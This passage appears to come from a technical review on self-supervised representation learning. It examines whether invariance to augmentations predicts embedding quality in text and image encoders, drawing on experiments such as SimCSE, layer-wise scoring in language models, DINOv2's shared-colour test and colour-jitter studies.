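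*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that few studies have compared the scores directly, and that one from 2023 gave only overall results, without systematically examining the influence of architecture, embedding size or training objective. Embedding size alone can change a ranking, because an embedding of 2,048 numbers can have a far higher effective rank than one of 384.

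Even with labels, which of two encoders is better can depend on the task, and when it does, no single score can rank them correctly for every task. Demirel and colleagues compared λ-JEPA, their own method built on SACReg, with iBOT, an extension of DINO. They trained the same small vision transformer with each method for 100 passes through ImageNet. iBOT did better on ImageNet (70.9% against 69.7%), but λ-JEPA did better on average over eight other image collections (77.6% against 75.9%).

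## Does invariance predict quality in text embeddings?

The evidence that invariance predicts embedding quality is weaker for text than for images. Few edits to a sentence reliably preserve its meaning, and the best-known test of invariance scores in language models compared the layers of one small model. In that test, the scores correlated with performance, but so did scores computed without altered text. The layers that performed best also do not seem to have been the most invariant.

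### Why few edits are safe

In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) attribute the difficulty of augmenting text to its discreteness. A slight colour shift in a photograph of a flower alters every pixel value a little, and the photograph still shows a flower. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because an edit either keeps a word or replaces or deletes it. Deleting "not" from "The treatment is not safe" reverses the sentence's meaning.

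Their experiments with labelled pairs show how much it matters which sentences are paired. They used datasets in which people read a sentence, then wrote one that must be true if the first is true (an entailment) and one that must be false (a contradiction). They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to give both sentences in a pair similar embeddings. Then they measured the Spearman correlation, multiplied by 100, between the embeddings' similarities and human ratings on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs.

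Pairing sentences with their entailments gave a score of 84.9, and pairing them with contradictions gave 77.6. The best result, 86.2, came from using entailments as partners and contradictions as extra negatives. An edit that accidentally reverses a sentence's meaning therefore trains the network to match sentences it should separate. The score of 77.6 is still not low, probably because the benchmark rewards recognising a sentence's topic as well as its exact meaning, and a contradiction usually shares the original sentence's topic.

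### Dropout as an augmentation

SimCSE's unlabelled version relies on dropout instead of changing the words. Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random share of the values inside a network to zero, by default 10%. SimCSE passes each sentence through the network twice, and the two embeddings differ slightly because dropout zeroes different values each time. They form the positive pair, the other sentences in the batch supply the negatives, and the loss is InfoNCE.

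Gao and colleagues trained BERT this way on a million Wikipedia sentences. They also tried other kinds of positive pairs, with dropout still on.

| Difference between the two views | STS-B score |
|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| Crop that keeps 90% of the sentence | 77.8 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| Next sentence used as the partner | 67.1 |
| Crop that keeps 70% of the sentence | 63.6 |
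| 15% of the words replaced by BERT's guesses | 62.2 |

Training needs some variation between the views. The score fell to 71.1 without dropout, and to 43.6 when dropout zeroed the same values in both passes. In both cases the two embeddings of a sentence are identical, so training can only push different sentences apart. The gap between 71.1 and 43.6 suggests that the missing variation was not the only problem. Too much variation also hurt, and the score fell to 71.0 when dropout zeroed half the values.

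The researchers tracked alignment and uniformity during training. Their positive pairs were sentence pairs that people had rated above 4 out of 5 for similarity. Deleting a word improved alignment, while dropout alone kept it steady. But deleting a word improved uniformity less than dropout alone did, and it produced worse embeddings.

### Two passages from one document

Cropping did better in a more recent comparison. In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) started from MPNet, a language model similar to BERT, and trained it further on 24,347 abstracts of machine-learning papers. In the cropping version, a positive pair was two passages from the same abstract, each two sentences long. In the dropout version, the pair came from passing one such passage through the network twice. The rest of the training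 was the same.

They tested both versions on 19 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes classification, clustering, search and sentence similarity. In a second test, they trained a separate model without labels on each of six text collections, then classified each text by its ten nearest neighbours in the same collection. The table also gives results for SBERT, a model trained on over a billion text pairs from curated sources.

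| Test | Before training | Dropout | Crops | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 MTEB tasks, average over task types | 38.9% | 46.9% | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, six collections | 46.5% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59.5% |

Crops beat dropout on 16 of the 19 tasks, and on 16 and 15 when the researchers started from two other language models. This seems to contradict SimCSE's results because cropping refers to different things in the two papers. Gao and colleagues removed part of a single sentence, which can remove part of its meaning, whereas González-Márquez and colleagues paired passages that share a topic but may use quite different words.

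The released SimCSE model outperformed the cropping model on all three sentence-similarity tasks, including STS15, where it scored 82.3 to cropping's 72.5. But when SimCSE's augmentation and cropping were compared using the same training setup, cropping scored higher on STS15, 72.5 to 63.5. The released model's advantage on sentence similarity may therefore come from training choices other than the augmentation.

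Training on crops teaches a network to ignore which part of a document a passage comes from. This should help search more than classification, and the search score rose by 20.0 percentage points while the classification score rose by only 2.7. But much of the improvement did not depend on the subject matter of the training text. Training on Reddit posts raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on the machine-learning abstracts by 14.7 points, only 5.3 points less than training on the abstracts themselves. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from adapting a model trained on individual words to represent whole texts.

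The nearest-neighbour test may not require much understanding either. The researchers removed all transformer layers, leaving only a learned vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and trained them from scratch on crops. Accuracy was only 3.5 points lower on average than for the full pretrained model, but the simple version did much worse on MTEB tasks from outside its training data.

### Comparing every layer of a language model

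These experiments show which augmentations help, but they don't test whether more invariant embeddings are better. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this by measuring invariance at every layer of a language model.

Skean and colleagues used the output of each layer of several models as an embedding and tested it on 32 MTEB tasks. The models included BERT, Pythia-410M, a small model that predicts the next token, and Mamba-370M, which also predicts the next token but has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task.

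Part of the gap between the best layer and the last layer comes from choosing the best layer by its task results. A layer chosen this way would look somewhat better than the last layer even if the differences were due to chance. This method also requires labels, so someone without them needs another way to choose.

The researchers therefore computed several scores for each layer and compared them with task performance. Three of the scores, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, use pairs of altered texts. The researchers made each pair from two copies of the same text, adding random typing errors to each copy separately. These errors split words with spaces, changed or deleted characters, and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard.

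DiME, short for "difference of matrix-based entropies", measures how much the correct pairing of views matters. Let K be a table of similarities between texts. Its entropy S(K) is the logarithm of its effective rank, computed with RankMe's formula from the eigenvalues of K. Let K₁ and K₂ be the tables for the two sets of views. Multiplying them entry by entry, written K₁ ∘ K₂, gives a table in which two texts count as similar only if they are similar in both sets. Then

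DiME = E[S(K₁ ∘ K₂′)] − S(K₁ ∘ K₂)

where K₂′ is K₂ with its texts in a random order, and the average is over all orders.

Suppose an encoder ignores typing errors, gives two texts about tulips the same embedding, and gives two texts about cars another embedding at right angles to it. With the correct pairing, the texts form two equal groups and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. Two-thirds of the random orders mix the topics, so no two texts are similar in both sets and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. In the other third, the entropy stays at 0.69. The average over the random orders is 1.16, so DiME is 0.46.

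A constant encoder has a DiME of 0, because the order makes no difference. But DiME is also 0 for an encoder that ignores typing errors and places all four texts at right angles to one another. DiME can therefore be low even when invariance is perfect.

The next table shows how each score correlates with task performance in Pythia-410M. Three of the scores use no altered text. Curvature measures how sharply the embeddings turn from one token to the next, prompt entropy measures how widely the token embeddings within one text are spread, and dataset entropy measures how widely the embeddings of different texts are spread.

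| Score | Uses altered text | Distance correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Yes | 0.86 | −0.84 |
| InfoNCE | Yes | 0.84 | −0.80 |
| LiDAR | Yes | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| Curvature | No | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| Prompt entropy | No | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Dataset entropy | No | 0.81 | −0.77 |

### Which way the correlation runs

Skean and colleagues emphasise the distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. It runs from 0 to 1, so it can be equally high whether performance rises or falls as a score rises. A high value therefore doesn't show that more invariant layers are better.

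The Spearman correlations with task performance are negative for LiDAR and DiME. Layers with higher scores did worse, even though both scores tend to be higher when altered copies of a text are easy to match. LiDAR was lowest in Pythia's middle layers, where task performance tends to be best. Choosing the layer with the lowest DiME for each task improved Pythia's average score by 3% over the last layer.

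The direction of the InfoNCE correlation is unclear. A low InfoNCE loss indicates strong invariance, so a correlation of −0.80 would mean that more invariant layers did better. But the caption of the same figure describes the relationship as positive, which would mean that they did worse.

The negative signs don't show that invariance is harmful, because neither LiDAR nor DiME measures invariance alone. LiDAR can fall when an encoder becomes more invariant along one direction, and DiME can be 0 for a perfectly invariant encoder.

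The paper's theory doesn't settle the direction either. For N texts X with embeddings Z, it proves that

log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z)

where I is mutual information and H is an entropy comparable to dataset entropy. A layer can therefore have a low InfoNCE loss only if its entropy is high, and Skean and colleagues describe high-entropy embeddings as often more robust. In Pythia, however, layers with higher dataset entropy did worse.

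The comparison also has few independent data points. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, and each modifies the previous layer's output, so most properties change gradually with depth. Any score that peaks or dips near the middle will correlate with performance that peaks there. This could explain why curvature, which doesn't use altered text, did about as well as DiME and better than LiDAR.

The choice of edits also limits the result. Semantic tasks need invariance to changes of wording, which the experiment did not test. An embedding that is invariant to typing errors may still place "The film was dull" far from "I was bored throughout". Misspelling a word also changes how a language model splits it into tokens, so the scores partly measure how well a layer reassembles words from fragments.

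Skean and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Llama 3, a larger language model, gives more support to the idea that invariance predicts quality. Two of the versions were trained further to produce text embeddings, one with SimCSE's dropout pairs and the other with both dropout pairs and labelled data. Both were more invariant to typing errors than the original, although prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other. However, three closely related models are too few to establish a general relationship.

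### Where the best layer lies

In image models, the last layer is usually the best. Skean and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy at every layer of seven kinds of vision transformer, including DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layers in every model except AIM, where it peaked in the middle. AIM predicts the patches of an image one after another, much as Pythia predicts tokens.

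The researchers attribute the difference to this sequential, or autoregressive, training. But AIMv2, which predicts both image patches and text in sequence, had no such peak, so autoregressive training doesn't always produce one. They explain the image models' results with dataset entropy rather than the invariance scores. Dataset entropy rose steadily with depth in most of the non-autoregressive models. If invariance also rises with depth in these models, as *SEIS* found in the image networks it tested, it rises along with accuracy, unlike LiDAR in Pythia.

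Training a language model to produce embeddings can also change which layer gives the best ones. González-Márquez and colleagues object that Skean and colleagues' result is weak evidence about text embeddings because the models had no such training. When they trained MPNet on crops, the last layer had the highest average MTEB performance, but when they trained it on dropout pairs, the second-to-last layer did.

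Studies from 2026 also put the best layer later than the middle. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that MTEB performance rose in the early layers, dipped at intermediate depths and recovered near the top. It typically peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. *ReverseEOL* tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, using prompts to obtain embeddings without further training. The last layer was never the best on sentence similarity, and the second-to-last was usually the best or close to it. The finding that the last layer of a model trained to predict words is often not the best has held up, but the best layer need not be in the middle.

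### Choosing layers by geometry alone

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, provide evidence that scores computed without altered texts can partly succeed at finding the best layer, which suggests that invariance isn't essential for finding it. Across 25 language models and 13 datasets, they found that the best layer depended on how the tokens were combined into a single embedding. It was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases when they averaged the tokens, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used a special summary token.

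They then designed a score for choosing a layer without labels:

G = R + C + S + P

None of the terms R, C, S and P uses augmented texts. R is high when the singular values of the embeddings depart from a simple power law. C rises with the effective rank. S is higher for layers whose weakest directions are not too weak compared with the strongest, and whose embeddings have a high intrinsic dimension. P is a fixed term that is highest for layers about four-fifths of the way through the network.

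Batra and colleagues tested the score on 12 of the models, all encoders like BERT, in 383 combinations of model, task and test setup. Using labels to choose the best layer improved performance by 3.00 percentage points over the last layer. Choosing the layer by their score improved it by 1.20 points, or 40% of that gain, and choosing by effective rank alone improved it by 0.45.

Some of the gain comes from the preference for late layers, which is an assumption about depth rather than a property of the embeddings. Without P, the gain was 0.73 points, or 24% of the possible gain. The score was also much less useful for models that predict the next token, such as Pythia, where it gained only 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points in tests limited to multiple-choice questions.

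A score that works for one model may not work for another. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, used each of several scores to choose four layers, then joined those layers' embeddings. On seven text-classification tasks, the layers chosen by curvature gave BERT-large an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for its last four layers. For ModernBERT, a newer model, curvature gave 55.7%, slightly worse than the 56.3% from the last four. A method that used labels did better than curvature on both models, reaching 73.3% on BERT-large and 64.9% on ModernBERT.

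Geometry can also help to compare different models. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, studied 25 models built to produce text embeddings, on 30 MTEB tasks. For each model, they found the main directions along which texts vary at the input and at the last layer, and computed the angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on between the two sets of directions. Their score is

d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

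which is large when the network has turned the main directions far from where they started. This score and two others based on nearest neighbours all correlated positively with MTEB performance, and d had the strongest correlation. They needed only the texts, without labels or altered copies.

It is therefore possible to predict the quality of a text embedding without measuring invariance, to the limited extent that anyone can predict it without labels. Good embeddings may still be invariant, because the geometric scores may be high in the same layers and models whose embeddings change little when a text is reworded. Batra and colleagues' main comparison includes no score based on altered texts, so it doesn't show whether adding one would improve the choice of layer.

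## Does invariance do the work, or do augmentations only add data?

An encoder trained on cropped and recoloured photographs learns to ignore those changes, but it also learns from far more distinct images than the original dataset contains. The extra images alone might explain the better embeddings, with invariance as a by-product.

### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the invariance hypothesis, augmentations help because training requires the network's outputs for two augmented views of an image to agree. The network has to drop whatever differs between the views, such as the tint, and the features that remain are more useful. The data-enlargement hypothesis is that they help by supplying more varied inputs. If a thousand photographs are each recoloured in a hundred ways, the network has a hundred thousand images to learn from, and any one of them is harder to memorise.

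If augmentations only add data, they should matter less as the training set grows, because real photographs already vary in colour, framing and light. If they help because the model learns to make the embeddings of different views agree, more photographs can't replace them. In Van Assel and colleagues' linear model, for example, a nuisance feature that the augmentations don't change can remain in the embedding even with unlimited data.

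The predictions also differ if both views of a photograph get the same colour change. The network is still trained on recoloured images, but the loss no longer requires it to match a pink tulip with a blue one. If augmentations only add data, the embedding should be almost as good as when each view gets its own colour change, whatever the size of the training set. If colour invariance matters and only matching can teach it, the embedding should be worse, however large the training set is.

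Learning theory gives a reason to expect the benefit of added data to shrink. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, build on a known bound for the expected gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones:

|gap| ≤ √(2R² I(S; W) / m)

Here m is the number of training examples, I(S; W) is the information the trained weights W retain about the training set S, and R limits how widely the loss can vary (½ for a loss between 0 and 1). If the weights retain 200 units of information about 1,000 images, the bound is 0.32, and it falls to 0.22 if augmentation halves that information. With 100,000 images and the same amounts of information, the bound falls from 0.032 to 0.022, a reduction one tenth as large.

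Bouyahia and colleagues extend this bound with a term for how much the augmented images differ from real ones and another for sensitivity to the augmentations. Mild augmentations do little to stop memorisation, while severe ones distort the data. The theory covers learning with labels, so it applies to self-supervised learning only by analogy. It also treats invariance and reduced memorisation as two effects of the same augmentations, and both hypotheses could be partly right.

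### Six methods under five sets of augmentations

Augmentations clearly matter on a training set the size of ImageNet. Morningstar and colleagues trained six methods with five increasingly varied sets of augmentations and repeated each setup five times. BYOL's set is SimCLR's plus solarization, which inverts bright pixels, with slight changes to some settings. Multi-crop adds several small crops to the usual two large ones. The table gives average linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

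| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo-v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 43.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 21.4% | 49.8% | 65.1% |
| Crops and colour | 65.4% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| SimCLR's set | 68.7% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 74.2% |
| BYOL's set | 69.5% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| Multi-crop | 71.2% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 78.0% | 75.9% |

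Moving from crops alone to multi-crop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Even the small change from SimCLR's set of augmentations to BYOL's added 2.3 points without lengthening training. MoCo-v3 did worse with multi-crop than with BYOL's set, mainly because several runs were unstable.

Morningstar and colleagues then tested parts of the algorithms by adding and removing them. A slow-moving copy of the network added 1.8 points on average and a predictor added 0.3, while a larger network added about 2.2. Richer augmentations added about 5 points over SimCLR's set, so they attribute more of the progress from SimCLR to DINO to richer augmentations than to the new algorithms.

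How much an ingredient helps depends on what it is combined with, and dividing the credit this way doesn't account for that. Moving from SimCLR's augmentations to multi-crop gained 15.6 points for DINO but only 2.5 for SimCLR. The predictor adds little on average, but BYOL scored 0.1% without one.

The comparison also can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because each richer set of augmentations both gives the network more varied images and requires invariance to more kinds of change.

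### Giving both views the same colours

In 2024, members of the team that built DINOv2 tried to separate the effect of invariance from the effect of added data. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), the largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million images. An automatic process chose these images from a larger pool because they resembled images in established datasets.

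DINOv2 combines DINO's loss with a second loss called iBOT. The student receives a crop with some small patches hidden, and the teacher receives the whole crop. iBOT trains the student to match the teacher's outputs for the hidden patches.

Normally, the program changes the colours of each view independently. In the team's "Shared" condition, all views of a photograph got the same colour changes. Both views of the flower might be bluish pink the first time it appeared in training and nearly grey the next time. The network therefore saw the flower in many colours but never had to match two views whose colours had been changed differently.

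Sharing the colour changes lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, but by only 0.4 points on the 142 million images. The team concluded that the colour augmentations help mainly by enlarging the training set.

They also removed the colour changes, and then the random resizing of crops. With enough training data, crops alone produced embeddings that matched the best results of the time. On ImageNet, by contrast, Morningstar and colleagues' DINO reached only 49.8% with crops alone. The team warned that limited computing power can mislead researchers, because experiments on small datasets make hand-designed augmentations look indispensable.

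The small loss from sharing colours is good evidence that DINOv2 doesn't depend much on matching different colours. But if augmentations only added data, sharing should have barely lowered the score on ImageNet-1k too. The 1.3-point loss there suggests that matching across colours helps somewhat when photographs are scarce. The remaining 0.4 points could be partly chance, since repeated runs in Morningstar and colleagues' experiments often differed by a few tenths of a point.

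The two training sets also differ in image quality, not only in size. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* reports that the quality of DINOv2's images mattered even more than their number, so some of the change from 1.3 to 0.4 points may come from better-chosen images.

The result might not hold for SimCLR either, because giving both views the same tint lets the model match them by colour again. DINOv2 may be less vulnerable to this shortcut because a crop's colour histogram isn't enough to predict the teacher's output for one hidden patch.

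### How much invariance the experiment removed

The team also measured the similarity between embeddings of altered copies of the same photograph. It was 0.69 with the standard augmentations, 0.64 with shared colours and 0.56 with crops alone.

Sharing the colours therefore removed the requirement to match different colours but hardly reduced the invariance. Accuracy also changed little, as we would expect if invariance matters and the encoder still had most of it. The experiment is good evidence that training need not enforce colour invariance, but weaker evidence that an embedding can do without it. The encoder may have learned some of this invariance from the photographs. A large collection shows tulips in many colours and under different lighting, so shape is often a better guide than colour to what another crop contains.

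Training with crops alone is a stronger test, because similarity fell further and the embeddings were still good. How much invariance was left depends on how similar the embeddings of unrelated photographs are. We can rescale the scores so that 0 means "as different as unrelated photographs" and 1 means "identical":

(similarity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If unrelated photographs had a similarity of 0.1, the three scores would become 0.66, 0.60 and 0.51, so the crop-only encoder would have kept most of its invariance. If unrelated photographs had a similarity of 0.5, the scores would become 0.38, 0.28 and 0.12, and the encoder would have lost most of it.

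The crop-only version of DINOv2 still matched different crops of the same photograph. Its iBOT loss also required the student's output for a partly hidden crop to match the teacher's output for the whole crop. The experiment therefore tested invariance to colour and size but kept the requirement to ignore which part of the photograph is visible.

### Giving both views the same crop

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, ran a test close to the missing one. They trained a vision transformer with DINO's loss on ImageNet-1k for 100 passes. In one condition, all the views of a photograph showed the same crop in different colours. If the program drew a new crop each time it loaded a photograph, as is usual, the network still saw many different crops but never had to match one with another.

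The researchers fitted linear probes and also tested whether the encoder could match parts of objects. For example, they took a point on one cat's ear and used the features of image patches to find the same part on another cat.

| Views of each photograph | Linear-probe accuracy | Parts matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two different large crops | 72.6% | 31.2% |
| One large crop in four different colourings | 38.5% | 20.1% |
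| One large crop and eight small ones | 57.0% | 10.6% |
| Large crops from two photographs of the same class | 38.3% | 7.3% |

Using the same crop for every view lowered accuracy by 34 points, while applying the same colour changes to every view lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 1.3 points on the same photographs. Extra data can't easily explain such a large drop, because the network still trained on varied crops and colours. Matching different crops must therefore improve accuracy in a way that varied images alone do not.

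That contribution may come from a harder matching task rather than from invariance. Views with identical layouts may be too easy to match, as with Ericsson and colleagues' Appearance encoder. Two different crops are harder to match, and the network may learn better features as a result, even if invariance to cropping is useless in itself.

The last row of the table suggests that more invariance is not always better. Matching different photographs of the same class produced embeddings that were poor even for classification, although it should have taught the network to ignore everything except the class. Same-class pairs had worked well on ImageNet in Bordes and colleagues' experiments with SimCLR, so the poor result may depend on the method.

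Other results in the paper suggest that the number of views matters separately. Adding eight small crops to the two large ones raised linear-probe accuracy from 72.6% to 79.3% but hardly changed part matching, which rose from 31.2% to 32.0%. Using four large crops instead gave 75.7% on the linear probe and 32.9% on part matching. Sunagad and colleagues attribute the gain in classification to the greater variety of views. That explanation fits the data-enlargement hypothesis better than their single-crop result does.

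All of these experiments used ImageNet-1k, and the researchers leave open how much each component matters with more data. Using one crop for every view might hurt performance less with 142 million images, as was the case for sharing colours.

### Learning from hidden patches

Masked autoencoders and I-JEPA don't train the encoder to give two recoloured views the same output, so they are another way to test whether an embedding needs this matching.

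A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into patches and hides most of them, typically 75%. The encoder processes only the visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output with placeholders for the missing patches and is trained to reconstruct their pixels. An encoder with constant output would give the decoder no information about the image, so MAE needs no negatives or slow-moving copy of the encoder to prevent collapse.

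I-JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels. As *Converge to Surprise* (2026) sets out, each training step works as follows:

1. The program cuts an image into patches and chooses several target blocks of random size and shape.
2. It chooses a context block and removes any patches that overlap a target.
3. One encoder processes the context block, and a target encoder computes the embeddings of the target patches.
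4. A predictor receives the context embedding and the position of a target block, and tries to predict the embedding of every patch in the block.

Hiding patches is the only alteration I-JEPA needs, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) describes it as a replacement for hand-designed augmentations. I-JEPA still encourages a kind of invariance, because prediction becomes easier if the target encoder drops details that the visible patches don't reveal. But the predictor is given the target's position, so the embeddings of a petal and a stem can differ as long as one helps to predict the other. MAE puts even less pressure on the encoder to drop details such as colour, because the decoder has to restore them.

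MAE did worse than DINO on Van Assel and colleagues' corrupted photographs, but a newer version, Pixio, shows how well reconstruction can work with more data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Pixio in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* and trained it on 2 billion web images. They hid larger blocks of patches so that the network couldn't simply copy from neighbouring ones, gave the decoder more layers, and added more summary tokens, which collect information about the whole image.

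Pixio was especially good at tasks that depend on distance and shape. A linear model fitted to its frozen features estimated depth in photos of indoor rooms with an error of 0.366, compared with 0.559 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 model and 0.595 for the original MAE. Pixio also recovered camera positions better from several pictures of an indoor scene, scoring 80.5 against DINOv3's 68.5, although it was trained on one view of each image at a time. DINOv3 did slightly better on another depth test, which used street scenes.

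Yang and colleagues argue that reconstructing pixels introduces less human bias, because people choose the images but not which invariances to enforce. Their results are strong evidence that good embeddings for depth and three-dimensional shape don't require matching two views. The evidence is weaker for recognising categories, because they concentrated on tasks that need detailed information about each part of an image. Ignoring colour or position may still help more with naming a flower than with measuring how far away it is.

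Pixio's advantage also can't be credited to its training objective alone, because its training images differ from DINOv3's and Yang and colleagues changed several parts of MAE at once.

### What large models use

DINOv3 still learns by matching crops, even though it has far more training data than DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters, mostly on 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion. They used two large crops and eight small ones from each image, and kept the iBOT loss. A linear probe on the frozen model reached 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 86.5% for DINOv2.

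The data-enlargement hypothesis gives little reason to keep so many crops at this scale. The main training phase lasted a million steps of 4,096 images, about 4.1 billion in all. One step in ten used only ImageNet-1k, so each of those photographs came up about 320 times. The other steps drew on at least 1.689 billion images, so a typical web image came up about twice. Augmentation can't prevent much memorisation of a photograph seen only twice. The crops probably matter more here because they give the network views to match, although keeping them doesn't prove that the model needs them.

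DINOv3's data experiments also show that adding photographs doesn't always substitute for better training. In shorter runs, a linear probe reached 84.8% on ImageNet when the model was trained on the unselected pool and 87.2% when it was trained on the selected mixture. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%. How useful a training set is therefore depends heavily on what its photographs show, and recolouring them can't add a missing species.

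Colour changes also remain common. *Growing to See* (2026) follows DINOv3's public recipe for training on ImageNet, which includes colour distortion, conversion to grey, blur, solarization and flips. ImageNet is small enough that these augmentations would be worth keeping under either hypothesis. We can't tell from the recipe whether the 6.7-billion-parameter model benefits from them.

Augmentations designed for everyday photographs may not suit specialised images. If the 2024 result with DINOv2 holds more widely, a field with enough images need not design its own augmentations. Developers of medical models have so far mostly kept augmentation and looked for improvements elsewhere. *nnFoundation* (2026) adapted DINOv2 to three-dimensional medical scans and used augmentations designed for them. Changing the crops helped less than training for longer and enlarging the model, so the final version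 kept the original crops and augmentations.

*HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, removes colour augmentation from only one part of its training. Like DINOv3, it has a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. The earlier version receives each crop without colour augmentation, to provide a cleaner target.

Siméoni and colleagues trained a separate model for satellite images with the DINOv3 method and report that it surpassed all earlier approaches. On a traffic-sign benchmark, the main DINOv3 model scored 87.5%, compared with 78.2% for DINOv2. Both models learned from large and small crops, so the gain must come mostly from other changes, such as the larger model and training set. PE-core, an encoder trained on images with captions, scored 94.8%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute DINOv3's remaining disadvantage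 on images containing writing and symbols to its lack of paired text, which more crops or stronger invariance would not supply.

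## When does invariance erase what a task needs?

Invariance hurts a task that depends on the property the augmentations change. If an encoder gives a red tulip and a yellow tulip the same embedding, no classifier can use that embedding to sort tulips by colour. Trained encoders are seldom that invariant, and most measured losses are smaller than this example suggests. A task can also suffer when the augmentations preserve the property it needs, because the network may match views by an easier property and never learn the needed one.

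### Lost, or only hard to read

A low linear-probe score for a property doesn't show that the encoder has discarded it. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. The signs agree for red flowers and differ for yellow ones. The two numbers fully determine the colour, but a linear classifier gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. A small nonlinear network that multiplies the two numbers gets them all right.

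Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on labelled examples. The encoder receives the original photographs, with all their colours, so it can relearn a property that its frozen embedding lacked. Good results after fine-tuning therefore don't show that the property was in the embedding before.

### Colour

In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on STL-10 with SimSiam, using colour distortion of several strengths. To measure the loss of colour information, they estimated the mutual information between the photographs' embeddings and their colour histograms. As the distortion got stronger, the estimate fell, and so did linear-probe accuracy on the Flowers and Food datasets. The estimate is a lower bound, so it can fall when colour information becomes harder to extract, even if none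 has been lost.

They explain the loss through SimSiam's predictor, whose best guess at the other view's output is the average output over all alterations of the photograph. The remaining training loss is the variance around that average, so any trace of the altered colours in the output increases it.

*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) compared the usual colour distortion with a more realistic kind. The realistic version picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, relights the photograph with the colour of light that an ideal glowing body would give off at that temperature, and then varies the brightness and contrast. This can make a red tulip look warmer or cooler, but not blue.

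They trained SimSiam on CIFAR-100 and fitted linear probes to CIFAR-100 and to flower photographs shrunk to 32 pixels on each side.

| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual distortion, with conversion to grey | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Realistic relighting | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The usual distortion gave the best result on CIFAR-100 and the worst on Flowers. Removing all colour changes raised accuracy on Flowers by 6.5 percentage points. The paper gives this gain as 12.75 points, but that is the gap between the usual distortion and realistic relighting. Relighting also beat the usual distortion on Flowers with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg, though by only 1.4 points with VICReg.

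The harm to flowers disappeared when Zini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on larger photographs, 224 pixels on each side. The usual colour distortion now did better than relighting on Flowers (93.2% against 90.3%) and on fruit and vegetables (67.6% against 65.8%), where one would expect colour to matter. Relighting did better on bird species (56.3% against 54.5%) and textures (77.4% against 71.4%). Zini and colleagues suggest that sharper pictures show enough shape and texture to identify a flower without relying much on colour. The harm from colour augmentation, for which flowers are the standard example, therefore seems to depend on how much other information the encoder gets from the image.

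The usual distortion also only partly protected against real changes in lighting. The researchers trained a classifier on bird or vegetable photographs under white light, then tested it under other lights. The encoder trained with relighting stayed accurate from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while the one trained with the usual distortion became less accurate as the light moved away from white.

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, examined how well colour could be recovered from the features of 13 published self-supervised encoders and one trained with labels. For each photograph, they trained a network to generate an image with the same features as the original. The images generated from the supervised encoder's features had cleaner colours than those from the self-supervised encoders. The researchers conjecture that heavy colour distortion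 during self-supervised training is responsible, but the encoders also differed in other ways. Washed-out colours show that colour has little influence on the features, but it may still have some.

The table gives accuracy on Flowers for some of the encoders from the same study, first with a linear probe on the frozen encoder and then after fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
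| PCL-v1 | 64.7% | 90.8% |
| InsDis | 83.4% | 89.5% |
| MoCo-v2 | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| BYOL | 94.5% | 94.5% |
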